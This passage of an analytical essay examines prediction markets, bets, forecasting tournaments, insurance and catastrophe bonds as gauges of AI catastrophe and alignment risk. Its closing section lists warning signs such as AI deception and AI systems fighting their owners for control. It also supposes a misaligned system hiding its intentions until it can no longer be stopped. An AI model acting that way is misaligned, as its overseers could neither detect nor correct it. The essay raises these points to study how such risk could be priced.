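A conditional market cancels all trades unless a stated condition holds. For example, traders could use two such markets to estimate the chance of extinction with and without a moratorium on advanced AI, and an observer could compare the prices. But a "no" share in either market would still be a bond, worth 82 cents if it paid in four years.

Conditional prices also don't distinguish causes from symptoms. In Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, AI has a 45% chance of nearly wiping out humanity by 2100 if someone shuts down a system before 2050 for seeking power, and 13% if nobody does. The chance is presumably higher with a shutdown because the shutdown is evidence that dangerous systems exist, not because it makes things worse. The market had only two traders, so the numbers mean little.

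A pessimist might instead bet that a moratorium will pass, because she expects to live longer if it does and will have more use for the money. Say a moratorium has a 10% chance, and she expects a 90% chance of surviving with it and 50% without. A "yes" share is worth up to

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 17 cents

to her, leaving interest aside. The extra seven cents reflect her view of how much safer the moratorium would make her. An observer could measure it only by knowing that the moratorium's true chance was 10%, and most traders will have no such motive.

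The odds in bets on growth also reflect only futures in which people survive, because neither side can collect if AI kills everyone before the bet is settled. In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if US output per person rises by at least 15% within a year before the end of 2033, according to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). At those odds, they break even if the chance of such growth is 20%. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet that treats good and bad economic outcomes alike, because Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but is undecided whether for better or worse.

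Manifold's market *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* comes closest to a price for successful alignment. Traders gave 27% to benign superintelligence, 33% to an "AI winter" (a long stall in progress), 17% to an international moratorium and 23% to other reasons. The question is conditional on survival, so every answer can pay out.

What the price measures is how often survivors owe their survival to safe AI. The question of interest is the reverse, how often AI turns out to be safe. If s is the chance that superintelligence arrives by 2035, a is the chance that it is then safe, and nothing else threatens humanity,

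0.27 = sa / (sa + 1 − s)

If the chance of superintelligence (s) is 30%, the chance of alignment (a) must be 86%, but if s is 60%, a is only 25%. The price of a contract that paid as soon as superintelligence arrived, before any disaster, could provide an estimate of s. The two prices together would imply the odds of alignment, which no bond or share price can do.

Both contracts would need the same definition of superintelligence and many more traders than the 28 in this market. Using real money would also distort prices. If safe superintelligence made traders ten times richer and σ were 1, a price of 27% would correspond to a belief of about 79%, so a small error about future wealth would greatly change the belief inferred from the price.

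### Forecasts of other people's forecasts

If nobody can wait for the outcome, forecasters can bet on opinion instead. *Bets on an Extreme Future* suggests betting on how people will bet later, when they are closer to the event and presumably know more. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* lists a market on whether Yudkowsky will say he is more than 50% sure that AI will kill everyone within a year. This market can pay out while everyone is alive, but traders only need to predict what Yudkowsky will say, not whether AI will kill everyone.

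In another Manifold market, 29 traders gave a 64% chance that the median AI expert in the next major survey would put the risk of an extremely bad outcome above 5%. Traders in Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100* bet on which estimate of AI risk would have been right in 2023. The market's creator plans to settle it by polling experts in 2100, but they will know that humanity survived, which may make the risk look smaller than it was.

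The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 used a more careful method called reciprocal scoring. Each forecaster predicts what a group of other skilled forecasters will say, and the closest prediction wins. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock et al., 2022) recommends the method for questions whose answers will come too late to be used for scoring forecasts. The idea is that forecasters can best predict what careful people will conclude by studying the evidence carefully themselves.

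| Median forecast for 2100 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | AI reduces humanity below 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |

A market in smaller disasters doesn't show what share of them would come close to extinction, but the tournament's forecasts can be used to estimate it. Dividing the median probability of near-extinction from AI by the median probability of an AI catastrophe suggests, very roughly, that superforecasters thought about one in six AI catastrophes would come close to extinction, and experts about one in four.

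But reciprocal scoring rewards agreement, so a mistake that everyone shares isn't penalized. Someone who has good evidence for a 20% risk but expects the group to say 1% does best by answering 1%. The participants most worried about AI also overestimated how worried others were, so they may have misjudged the group as well as the risk. Money played a limited role. *The Extinction Tournament* says most of the rewards were for persuasive arguments, predicting intermediate steps such as a small pandemic, and guessing other people's answers.

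### Liability insurance

Insurers have to price AI failures that courts and companies would survive, but during 2026 many chose not to cover them. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that AI exclusions spread through general liability policies, which cover injuries and damage to others, and through policies for professional mistakes. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most policies still did not mention AI in September, which leaves room for disputes over coverage. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects legal fights over the new exclusions too.

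Erin Kenneally, whose company collects evidence to help insurers price AI risks, warned in 2025 that insurers could repeat their costly ransomware mistakes with AI. A year later, she said that insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding cover for it, and that most companies had not bought a separate AI policy (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, said a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

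Insurers have little data on AI failures, and a single faulty model can cause losses at thousands of customers at once. Either is reason enough to exclude AI risks, so the exclusions don't show that insurers expect a catastrophe. The excluded risks are mostly ordinary ones, such as bad professional advice or copyright claims. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026), Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The company also warned investors in its IPO filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of the insurance market.

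Premiums reveal little about the risk of such an incident because policies cap what the insurer pays. Suppose a policy pays at most $50 million, and the insurer sees a 1% yearly chance of a $20 million lawsuit. The lawsuit adds $200,000 to the insurer's expected costs. A 0.1% chance of an accident that kills a million people adds only $50,000, even though the expected harm, at $10 million per life, is $10 billion. A 0.1% chance of extinction adds nothing. On AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor, similarly said that no plausible policy would cover a million deaths and that the company responsible would go bankrupt.

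### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers pass some of their largest risks to investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors earn a high interest rate but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. If the yearly chance of losing everything is 2%, they need at least two percentage points more interest than a Treasury bond pays. A bond tied to AI accidents would therefore give a fairly direct price for the risk of those accidents.

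Catastrophe bonds in 2026 covered risks related to AI catastrophe. ProgramBusiness' *Insurers Turn to Catastrophe Bonds to Expand Data Center Risk Coverage* (2026) describes bonds that help insure data centers. These bonds protect the owners of the buildings and chips, not people harmed by the AI running there. Cyber catastrophe bonds are more relevant because AI can carry out cyberattacks. In July, the investment firm Man Group argued that existing cyber bonds should withstand the disruption from Claude Mythos, Anthropic's model with advanced hacking abilities. Artemis' *Catastrophe bonds and insurance-linked securities news* (2026) explains that these bonds pay only after a single event causes very large losses. A long series of moderate attacks might never trigger them.

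By early September, no insurer had issued a new cyber bond that year in the main market for institutional investors, and an analyst at the risk-modeling firm CyberCube described AI as a future factor (Artemis, *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*, 2026). Even a bond on AI accidents would not measure the fear of extinction, because that fear would raise the yields of that bond and a Treasury bond equally.

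### Making near misses expensive

Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes limited harm in a way that could easily have become an uninsurable catastrophe. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that courts can make developers pay for the risk of such a catastrophe only in these near-miss cases.

Hanson's *Foom Liability* offers a formula for the damages:

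D = (M + H) × F^N

The developer would pay (H + M) × F^N, where H is the harm to the victims, M and F are numbers that lawmakers would choose, and N is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs include deception, self-improvement, theft and an AI system fighting its owners for control. With M at $1 million and F at 2, a $10 million accident would cost the developer $11 million if there were no warning signs, $352 million if there were five and $2.8 billion if there were all eight. Developers would have to carry insurance, so premiums would rise if insurers came to think near misses were more likely. Yudkowsky said he could see the scheme helping if governments enforced it worldwide.

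These premiums would be much more relevant to alignment than today's, because they would depend on whether AI systems deceive and resist their owners. But lawmakers would choose how heavily each warning sign counts, so doubling F would raise premiums even if the danger stayed the same. Insurers would price the chance of a near miss, not the chance that the next incident kills everyone. If a misaligned system hid its intentions until it could no longer be stopped, there might be no near misses, and premiums could stay low until the catastrophe.
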